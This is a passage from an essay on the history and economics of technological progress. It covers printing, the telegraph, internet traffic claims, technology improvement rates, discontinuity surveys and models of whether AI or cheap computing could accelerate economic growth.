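Even a large effect on these cities would have been hard to see in Europe as a whole. The 135 printing cities in Dittmar's sixteenth-century comparison had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500. An extra 20 percentage points of growth would have added about 640,000 people by 1600, and the higher estimate would have added about 2.5 million, in a Europe of roughly 100 million. Many of these people had moved from the countryside, so the cities' growth overstates the gain to the whole economy.

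Printing had a feedback loop, since the first known manual on casting type was a printed book, published in 1540. But the technology then changed little for centuries. In Dutch data that Dittmar cites, the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then took another three hundred years to halve. Presses also spread the religious quarrels behind the Thirty Years War, which depopulated many German cities. Between 1500 and 1800, German cities with early presses grew more slowly than those without.

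### The telegraph and the price of cotton

Printed books still travelled by cart and ship. The electric telegraph let messages travel faster than people or goods, and the Atlantic cable of 1866 offers an unusually clear test of the value of faster messages. Engineers had been trying to lay a lasting cable for almost ten years. One laid in 1858 worked for three weeks, too slowly for business, and another snapped in 1865. Few people expected the 1866 attempt to succeed, so merchants had little reason to change their plans beforehand.

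Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used newspapers from New York and Liverpool to collect cotton prices, shipments and the arrival dates of news. The data cover 604 working days, spanning a year on either side of the transatlantic telegraph cable's opening. The average age of the latest news from Liverpool fell from 10 working days to 1.3.

Cotton merchants bought in New York and sold in Liverpool, so they had to guess what British mills would pay when the cotton arrived. Before the telegraph cable, they based their guesses on old prices. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes a rise in British demand that raised New York prices only on 9 October, when a steamship brought the news. Merchants then exported an unusually large amount of cotton.

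After the cable opened, the average price gap between New York and Liverpool fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence per pound. The variance of the gap, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%. New York's average daily exports to Liverpool rose from 460 bales to 632 and varied more from day to day, as merchants responded to more recent news.

The American Civil War had ended only three months before Steinwender's data begin, so trade might have been settling down anyway. She therefore also used the weather, which made some steamships cross faster than others before the cable. Each extra day of delay made the price gap about 23% more variable. When the cable later broke down for short periods, prices in the two markets diverged again. A gradual recovery from the war does not easily explain these brief changes.

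Steinwender estimates that the transatlantic telegraph cable produced a gain worth 8% of the yearly value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from better timing, because more cotton reached Liverpool when mills wanted it most, and the rest came from higher average trade. This was a large gain for one industry, but it equalled only about a quarter of one per cent of American national income, because cotton made up about half of American exports in this period and exports were roughly 6% of national income. Some of the gain also went to British buyers.

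The gain also came only once. News that is nine days fresher helps merchants ship cotton better every year, but the improvement doesn't grow from year to year. National income rises slightly and then grows at its old rate. Steinwender notes that her figure leaves out slower effects that other researchers have proposed, such as fuller ships, trading in cotton futures and the spread of production methods to other countries.

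### Cheaper letters and new inventions

For communication to raise the growth rate for longer, it has to help people produce more ideas. In 1840 Britain replaced expensive, distance-based postage with a uniform charge of one penny. Hanlon and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, used patents and citations in the journal *Philosophical Transactions* to study how this affected science and technology. Clancy (2022), in *July 2022 updates*, writes that they found the same kinds of effects as studies of the early internet, in which firms linked to each other by internet were more likely to patent together or cite each other's work. Aneja and Xu (2022), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, report a similar pattern in the United States, where more patents involved people from different cities as civil service reform made city post offices more reliable.

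Of these cases, this one supports Hanson best, because it links communication directly to invention. But more joint patents need not mean more inventions overall, since some of these inventors might otherwise have worked with somebody closer to home.

### Traffic that doubled every hundred days

The internet made long documents almost as fast to send as short messages. In the late 1990s, officials and executives repeated the claim that its traffic was doubling every hundred days, or every three months. Kevin Boyne of UUNet, whose network was probably the largest in the world, was still giving the three-month figure in September 2000.

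Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed with simple arithmetic that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. Doubling at that rate means growing 16-fold a year, or almost 17-million-fold in six years. The main American long-distance lines carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so by the end of 2000 they would have carried about 240 million terabytes a month, enough to send video to 500 million people day and night. Most users still had modems far too slow for this, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

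The claim had once been accurate. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found in *Growth of the Internet* that traffic roughly doubled each year between 1990 and 1994, when it reached 16 terabytes a month. It then doubled every 112 days on average for two years, reaching about 1,500 terabytes a month by December 1996. Growth then returned to roughly yearly doubling, and traffic reached between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Anyone who fitted a curve to the data in 1996 would have had good evidence that growth was accelerating, but it slowed within a year.

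Telecommunications companies built their networks for the faster rate. According to the figures in Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, they increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Because better equipment also let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, potential capacity rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

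Demand grew only fourfold while internet traffic was doubling every year, because in 1997 the internet was still a small part of the long-distance network. The table applies Odlyzko's shares and growth rates for 1997 over four years, with total demand in that year set to 100.

| Use of the network | Demand in 1997 | Yearly growth | Demand in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
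| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

The same arithmetic applied to British steam power when it overtook water and wind. Odlyzko writes that investors assumed an impossible growth rate for the internet and then mistakenly applied it to the whole network. Telecommunications shares crashed in 2000, once investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic.

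Many engineers knew by the late 1990s that internet traffic was not growing tenfold a year, as was claimed. In *off-topic*, a 2010 message to the NANOG mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko recalls meeting managers of AT&T's internet service at the end of 2000. They had been telling customers the tenfold figure and had never heard of research by Coffman and Odlyzko, at AT&T's own laboratory, which found that traffic was doubling each year. Many seemed disappointed by the true figure, as the story of explosive growth had helped them get money from the rest of the company. Engineers elsewhere had kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues. In a 2023 message to NANOG, Odlyzko gave his impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any traffic because better fibre came on the market.

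### Why total growth changed so little

All three technologies made some kind of communication much faster or cheaper, but the value of communication does not rise in proportion to its speed or volume, since a few timely words can be worth more than a large file. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American mobile phone calls came to about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000. That was less than a tenth of internet traffic, but mobile phone companies earned about twice as much from connecting customers as internet providers did.

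Use of communication also grew much more slowly than its capacity. Americans sent over 50,000 times as much mail in 2000 as in 1800, but mail per person grew by only 3.5% a year. Telephone calls per person grew by 4.2% a year during the twentieth century. Odlyzko found that even on the internet, new products and services other than the Web and browsers still took about ten years to spread widely.

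Better communication may have mattered more than the growth record suggests. If ideas were becoming harder to find, the telegraph, telephone and internet could have made a large contribution by preventing a slowdown, even though growth only held steady. Hanson could also answer that printing contributed to industry after a long delay, because the farmers' journals he mentions had to be printed. That is plausible, but it makes better sharing of ideas one of several conditions for faster growth, and it doesn't explain why growth sped up in the eighteenth century rather than the sixteenth.

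### Reading speed and attention

Better communication technology can deliver ideas faster, but people still need time to take them in. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At six characters a word and eight bits a character, that is about 190 bits a second. An ordinary modem of the late 1990s could carry 28,000 bits a second, so text could already arrive almost 150 times faster than anyone could read it. Faster connections have since made pictures and video practical, but they have not made people read faster.

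Long before computers, printers had produced more than one person could realistically read. The British Library catalogue that Dittmar used lists 27,873 editions from before 1501. A person who read one a day would need 76 years to finish them, though many were reprints. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

Researchers' limited attention limits how much better communication can add. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of her time looking for papers and exchanging messages, and the rest reading and thinking. Even if searching and messaging took no time, she would have only 25% more time for reading and thinking. She might still gain from a good search engine that helps her choose what to read, or from a colleague whose idea she would never have come across otherwise.

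In work that consists mostly of reading and reasoning, cheap communication has therefore made thinking the scarcer input. Fang and colleagues express a similar view in an equation for mental work:

P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

In this model, productivity (P) is a constant (A) multiplied by mental capacity (C), accessible knowledge (K) and effort (E), each raised to an exponent, and the three exponents add up to 1. Writing and printing raise knowledge, while AI raises capacity and effort. If each exponent is one-third, ten times as much knowledge makes people 2.2 times as productive, whereas ten times as much of both capacity and effort makes them 4.6 times as productive. But a large enough exponent on knowledge (β) would reverse this result, and Fang and colleagues do not estimate the exponents, so the model does not test whether intelligence matters more.

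Many machine readers of ordinary ability could relieve a shortage of attention. Greater intelligence would also help, because a better reader can tell sooner which papers matter.

The hundred-day claim shows that people can also lack a reason to use the knowledge and intelligence they have. The correct figure was available inside AT&T, and checking the false one required only multiplication. Hanson suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as a better way to share information about which innovations will be useful. They would reward insiders for revealing what they know. The stock market already rewarded investors for spotting such errors, but it did not correct this one until the companies had built far more capacity than they could use.

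## Speeds and sudden jumps across many technologies

The choice of example can make progress look explosive, as with internet traffic in 1995, or the opposite, as with nuclear electricity. Several groups of researchers have tried to avoid this problem by applying one method to many technologies. Some measured how fast the technologies improved, and others looked for sudden jumps.

### Thirty rates of improvement

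Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, collected long performance records for 28 technologies. Most of their measures divide a device's output by something users want to keep low, such as cost, weight or size. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, added two technologies and published the data. They used only record-breaking values and plotted the logarithm of performance against time. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a plot, and they took its slope as the yearly rate. A slope of 0.65 appears below as 65%, although performance then grows by 92% a year because the gains compound.

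| Technology | Measure | Yearly rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | Data × distance per dollar | 65% | 1.1 years |
| Wireless transmission | Data per second | 50% | 1.4 years |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 43% | 1.6 years |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 36% | 1.9 years |
| Genome sequencing | DNA letters per dollar | 29% | 2.4 years |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 9.5% | 7.3 years |
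| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 9.2% | 7.5 years |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 7% | 9.9 years |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | Yield per acre | 1.2% | 58 years |

Eight of the thirty technologies compute, store or transmit information, and their median doubling time is about two years. The median for the nine that produce, store, convert or carry energy is about seven and a half years. At those rates, an information technology improves about a thousandfold in twenty years, and an energy technology about sixfold. The main exception is sending information through electrical cables, which improved about as fast as sending power through them.

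AI is largely software running on chips, so it probably belongs with the fast group. But optical fibre, which only carries signals, improved fastest of all. So technologies that handle information tend to improve faster, whether or not they process it intelligently.

A straight line explains at least 90% of the variation in 21 of the 30 records, so steady exponential growth describes most of them well. That description is approximate, because several records contain only five to seven points, too few to reveal a modest acceleration. The rate for incandescent bulbs is 4.5%, measured in light per dollar, while the rate for LEDs is 36%, measured in light per lamp, so part of that eightfold gap may come from the choice of measure. However, *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports that the rates for the original 28 technologies were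 similar whether Magee and his colleagues divided by cost or by something else, such as volume.

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee sorted all US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each improves. The estimates range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. About 83% are below 25%, and the twenty fastest technologies are all kinds of software. These estimates are predictions from patent data, and such predictions can be far off. For electronic computation, the rate predicted from Triulzi and Magee's patent data is 102%, while the measured rate is 33%. None of the thirty technologies for which they had measured rates is a kind of software, so the figures for software are especially uncertain.

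### Why chips improve faster than engines

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, explain the spread with a short formula:

improvement rate = K × s / d

K is the growth rate of a pool of technical ideas that all technologies share. The other two terms describe the technology itself.

The term s measures how much performance changes with the size of a part. If engineers make the features of a chip 10% smaller, more transistors fit into the same space and each one switches faster. Computation per unit of volume depends on the cube of feature size, so it rises by 37%, and s is 3. A blast furnace improves as it gets bigger, because its capacity depends on its volume and its cost mostly on its surface. Making it 10% wider, taller and deeper gives only about 10% more capacity per dollar, so s is 1. A 10% change in size improves engines by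 10% or less.

The term d is the average number of parts that a change to one part affects, including the part itself. If changing one part disturbs three others, engineers have to adjust all of them before the device works better, and many attempts fail. Chip designers can isolate parts because the signals carry very little power. Designers of motors and engines have to match connected parts to transfer power efficiently and also deal with side effects such as waste heat.

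If the shared pool of ideas grows by 12% a year, a technology with s = 3 and d = 1 improves by 36% a year, and one with s = 1 and d = 3 improves by 4%. These values are only illustrative, but two ordinary engineering differences like these could produce most of the gap between processor chips and electric motors.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the part of the formula that concerns d. To estimate how much parts interfere with each other, they counted words such as "prevent" and "undesirable" in patents from 27 technologies. Technologies with fewer such words improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation in speed. Word counts are a crude measure of interference, so the true relationship could be stronger. But a field's patents might also mention many problems because the field has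 been slow to solve them.

Technologies that receive more effort don't necessarily improve faster. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that technologies with more patents did not improve significantly faster, and neither did those whose patents cited more scientific papers. The best predictor of improvement speed was how often other inventors cited a technology's patents within three years. These results suggest that effort alone would not make batteries improve as fast as chips, but because the study compares different technologies, it doesn't show what would happen if the effort put into batteries doubled.

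If the formula is right, anything that made the shared pool of ideas grow twice as fast would double every technology's rate of improvement. Batteries would double in performance every five years instead of every ten, and chips every year instead of every two. AI could have this effect by producing ideas, although slow technologies would remain slow relative to fast ones.

Basnet and Magee's model also includes a feedback loop. New ideas come from combining old ones, so a larger pool of ideas produces more new ones and grows exponentially. But the combinations can run out, since five basic ideas allow only 31. In their simulations, growth then stalled until science supplied another basic idea, and science needed better instruments to do that. With few basic ideas and slow science, the pool grew by 4 to 6% a year instead of about 12%. The model assumes a constant chance that two ideas combine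 successfully, so it gives a reason for steady growth but does not rule out an acceleration if that chance rose.

### Cost curves for 62 technologies

Falling costs show a similar pattern. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws by using earlier cost and production data for 62 technologies to forecast later costs. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, proposed by the engineer Theodore Wright in 1936, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law did only slightly better than its main rival, a general form of Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

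The two laws are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year under either law. If investment suddenly increased, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate under Moore's law. Wright's law therefore implies a feedback loop for any technology that attracts more buyers as it gets cheaper, because the extra production lowers costs further.

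*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. Each year, a technology's cost changes by an average rate plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new cost. Several fast years in a row can therefore happen by chance, without any change in the average rate.

### Turning a jump into years

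AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), led by Katja Grace and largely finished in 2020, examined 38 trends for discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. For each new record, the researchers calculated how long the earlier trend would have taken to make the same gain, then subtracted the time that had actually passed.

Nuclear weapons provide one of the largest jumps. Before them, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to roughly twice as powerful, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, which would have needed some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*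 uses more exact data and arrives at about 7,000 years.

The jump was so large mainly because atomic nuclei store far more energy than chemical bonds do. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes this jump from the sudden start of a chain reaction, which Yudkowsky used as an analogy for AI.

The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it. Ten events produced large, robust jumps. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was worth 351 years of progress in crossing speed. Another was the 1987 discovery of YBa2Cu3O7, a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, which was worth 140 years. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump, and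 on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

### Other measures, other counts

Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power suddenly cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, one of the early bombs cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 with the wartime research and factories included. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500, but the comparison is rough because that price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing, so nuclear weapons did lower costs, but more gradually.

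The 1858 Atlantic telegraph cable is a similar case. It was worth 2,085 years of progress in sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because engineers look hard for small improvements in them. The survey gives this idea some support. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. None of the six trends that came close to measuring a product's main purpose had a jump of a hundred years.

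The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, this jump equaled about 400 years of growth at the earlier rate. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in the late 1860s. Relative to that curve, the jump was only 11 to 13 years. The ship lost money, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

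Finally, the researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says they started from about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and that the results are probably heavily skewed. The 32% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a different sample of 50 technologies and judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. It supposes that a third of these might pass the stricter test, which would make 8%. Both figures rest on personal judgment, but together they suggest that large jumps are uncommon, though not extremely rare.

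### Jumps that started a faster trend

A jump moves a technology ahead once, while a lasting increase in its growth rate keeps adding to the gain. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She concludes that a jump may be a sign of further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

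Many of the faster rates did not last. The speed record for aircraft rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards, but the record for piloted jets has stood since 1976. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year at first and later by 5.7 degrees a year. The record at normal pressure then hardly moved between 1993 and 2023, although thirty more years at the faster rate would have brought it to room temperature. The explosive power of nuclear weapons per unit of weight rose about a thousandfold between 1945 and 1960, and no later weapon has gone much beyond the 1960 level.

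Some increases did last. After the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, and this continued until at least 1800. The brightest artificial light grew brighter by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly through lasers. But Singh and his colleagues found that rates of improvement stay roughly constant over time in most technologies. Fast exponential improvement is therefore common, at least among technologies that handle information, but a lasting increase in the rate is much rarer.

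### Base rates for AI

A trend in the AI Impacts survey had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% in ten years. Anyone who predicts such a jump in a particular measure of AI therefore needs a specific reason. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews several possible reasons, including how much more successful humans have been than other apes. But there are many measures of AI, so a jump in one of them would not be surprising. Someone who followed fifty unrelated measures would expect to see about one such jump every twenty years.

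The survey included two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The best chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 system that persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend in labelling images, although that trend was just two years old. So a small jump on a test can accompany a large change in how researchers work.

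Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. When explosives doubled in power every 500 years, a new explosive had to be only 15% more powerful than the last to be a hundred years ahead. To be that far ahead, a processor chip would need nearly six million billion times as many transistors as its predecessor. A sudden hundredfold increase would astonish the industry, but it would equal less than 13 years of progress and so would not count as a large jump. The low base rate therefore doesn't rule out abrupt changes in AI that people would find enormous.

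Steady progress can also have sudden effects when a technology has to pass a threshold before anyone can use it. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but they couldn't speed up Atlantic crossings until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Someone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted roughly when crossing speeds would jump, but past crossing speeds gave no warning. An AI system might face a similar threshold on long tasks that it has to finish without a serious mistake. If so, its error rate would give more warning than the number of such tasks it has completed.

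## Sixty years of cheaper computing

Computing is the closest precedent for AI, because it made one kind of mental work, calculation, vastly cheaper. Chips also improved quickly and steadily for decades, so the economy had plenty of time to respond. If cheaper mental work were enough to speed up everything else, we should see some sign of it in economic growth since the 1960s.

### Moore's law and Kurzweil's law

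In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years, and the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on Intel's processors grew at close to that rate for decades. People call this pattern Moore's law, although it describes what engineers have achieved rather than a law of nature.

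In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) sees Moore's law as one short part of a much older acceleration. He argues that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces better methods for the next, so progress speeds up. A successful technology also attracts more money and people, which speeds up progress further. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, the same doubling time that Henry Adams gave for coal power, and he expects the doubling time to shrink. The twenty-first century would then bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, compared with about 15,000 if the doubling time stayed at ten years.

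His best evidence is a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, based on 49 calculating machines and computers from the whole twentieth century. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, the last of five technologies on the chart, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

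Shrinking doubling times mean that growth was faster than exponential, but not necessarily hyperbolic. Kurzweil describes "double" exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Unlike a hyperbolic curve, such a curve never reaches infinity, though it becomes extremely steep. His Singularity is a time when progress would still be finite but would seem infinitely fast to people today.

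The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that growth of this kind always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. On the simplest S-curve, the growth rate depends on how much growth has already happened and how much remains before a ceiling. The early part looks exponential, and even at 13% of the ceiling, an exponential fitted to the curve's beginning is only 15% too high. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve but expects new technologies to keep taking over. Modis answers that the series of S-curves will itself form a larger S-curve.

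Modis is right that early growth gives little warning of a ceiling, but that also makes it hard to tell how high the ceiling is. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, has 57 billion, about 18 times as many as the 2012 Intel processor at the end of his chart. Kurzweil's timing was also off. He thought that making transistors smaller would stop working by 2019 and that a sixth technology would take over, but chip makers still rely on integrated circuits.

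### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for a more general acceleration is a list of milestones. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, while later ones, such as the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, took hundreds of thousands. Early tools took tens of thousands of years to develop, and he thought that by 2001 major changes in technology took only a few years. His charts plot the time between milestones against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

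The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends rest on "an arbitrary selection of milestones". People know more about recent events, so they tend to list more of them. Suppose an author picks ten milestones from the last 100 years, ten from the 900 years before that and ten from the 9,000 years before that. The average gaps are 10, 90 and 900 years, so the chart shows acceleration even if the world changed at a steady pace. Someone making such a list in 1500 would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1500.

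Kurzweil responded by combining lists that other people had compiled, which produced a similar line. This answers the charge that he chose events to suit his theory, but the compilers may also have remembered recent events better, and they had to decide what counts as one event. Most of the dates in Modis's list, for example, are averages for clusters of events.

Predictions based on the milestone pattern have also been poor. According to Modis, the pattern implied that 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the entire twentieth century. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended the line on one of Kurzweil's charts and found that the Singularity should have been imminent, forty years earlier than he forecast. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a chart with a logarithmic time axis. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he adds that the charts are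 meant only to show that major changes have come faster and faster. His mathematical point is fair, but it means that the milestones cannot be used to forecast when anything will happen. The record of computing speed is better evidence because it uses a measurable quantity, though it covers only one technology.

### A hundred million times the computing power

Kurzweil expected cheaper computing to accelerate the economy. In the 2001 essay, he argued that American output should grow by more than 3.5% a year. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checked this against growth from 2002 to 2024 and found only two such years, 2004 and 2021, the second of which was a rebound from the pandemic recession.

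In a later book, Kurzweil suggested that official statistics miss the value of free digital products. He valued the time Americans spend on social media at what they could have earned instead, which came to more than $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion in advertising revenue. A trillion dollars was about 5% of American output in 2019. If that value had built up over fifteen years, counting it would have raised yearly growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The correction would be worth making, but it would not reveal an acceleration on the scale he predicted.

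In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) compares growth in computing power with growth in income. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power available to people in the early 1970s, which takes about 27 doublings, or one every two years. Over the same period, American income per person has kept growing at its old rate of about 2% a year, so people are now slightly less than three times as rich.

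Output per hour in American businesses grew about twice as fast between 1995 and 2004 as in the two decades before, and economists attribute much of the speedup to computers. Growth then slowed again. As with electric motors in factories, the benefits came after a delay and did not permanently raise the growth rate.

Jones considers two explanations for the steady 2% growth. Electricity, engines and computers may all have been necessary just to keep growth from slowing, in which case AI might be the latest invention to do so. Or computers may speed up some tasks while other tasks limit overall growth. Computers can invert matrices (solve large systems of equations) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

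### Weak links

A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the gain from improving other tasks. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather. Better engines or computers could not have made up for the failed seal.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between inputs, written σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper and σ is 0.5, firms use ten times as much computing relative to other inputs, but their relative spending on it falls to a tenth of what it was. When σ is above 1, use rises faster than the price falls, so computing's share of spending grows.

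Information technology has accounted for between 3% and 4.5% of the value of American output since 1985, according to Jones's figures. If computers had kept doing the same tasks and σ had been well below 1, falling prices would have pushed this share towards zero. People helped prevent that by finding new uses for computers, but computing still did not dominate spending.

We can work out the most that free computing could add if it did no new tasks. Let X be the amount of software, Z everything else the economy uses, and Y total output. A simple formula with σ = 0.5 is

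1/Y = 1/X + 1/Z

1. Software's share of output, s, is the part of 1/Y that comes from software, so 1/X = s/Y and 1/Z = (1 − s)/Y.
2. If software becomes unlimited, 1/X falls to zero. New output therefore satisfies 1/Y′ = 1/Z.
3. Since 1/Z is (1 − s)/Y, new output is Y′ = Y/(1 − s).

Output therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), however much software is added. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so s = 0.02 and the limit is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. This is Jones's example, in which infinite software makes Americans only 2% richer.

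The result depends heavily on the elasticity. For any σ below 1, with the amount of everything else fixed, the factor is (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if the free task is 2% of the economy | Output if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times as high | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.08 times | 16 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, describes another of his illustrations, in which AI replaces all mental labour, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. The formula above gives 19% if σ is about 0.2. At σ = 0.5, the value that gives 2% for software, output would double. These numbers are illustrations of how weak links work, not forecasts.

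Evidence on the right value is limited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital (machines and buildings) and labour. This estimate supports a value below 1 but does not directly measure how easily one task can replace another.

Jones's 2% also leaves out the gain from moving the people and equipment that now produce software to other work. Including it would raise the total gain at σ = 0.5 to about 4%. The calculation also leaves out any new inventions that free software would make possible, which could raise growth for longer.

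The most important assumption is that free software would do only what software does now. If it could also do the work of accountants, engineers and managers, s would be much larger than 2%. The factor 1/(1 − s) is 2 when half of all tasks are free, 10 when 90% are and 100 when 99% are, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

History supports this emphasis on the number of tasks machines can do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023, even with the same improvements in machines. The figure is rough, because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. But it suggests that better computers contributed to growth mostly by taking over more work from people, rather than by getting faster at work they already did.

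### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, looked for signs that information technology was about to make growth explode. He published the final version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2021. An earlier version, Nordhaus (2017), sets out the model and six tests of production.

The model's two inputs are information capital, which includes computers and software and improves quickly, and labour, which stands for everything that grows slowly. If σ is below 1, the slow input eventually determines the growth rate, however cheap computing becomes. If σ is above 1, firms keep replacing labour with information capital, which can also help produce more information capital, and growth accelerates. In Nordhaus's example, the number of workers is constant, technology improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after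 about 70 years.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. It accelerates because a fast input replaces a slow one, so the machines do not need to become better at inventing. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, as Kurzweil described.

Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products whose prices fell quickly. Data on 89 kinds of American consumer spending since 1929 showed a slight shift away from them, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then checked, again with American data, for six things that should happen in production before a singularity.

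| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | It has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Failed |
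| Information capital's share of all capital rises | It has risen, though computer equipment's share fell recently | Passed |
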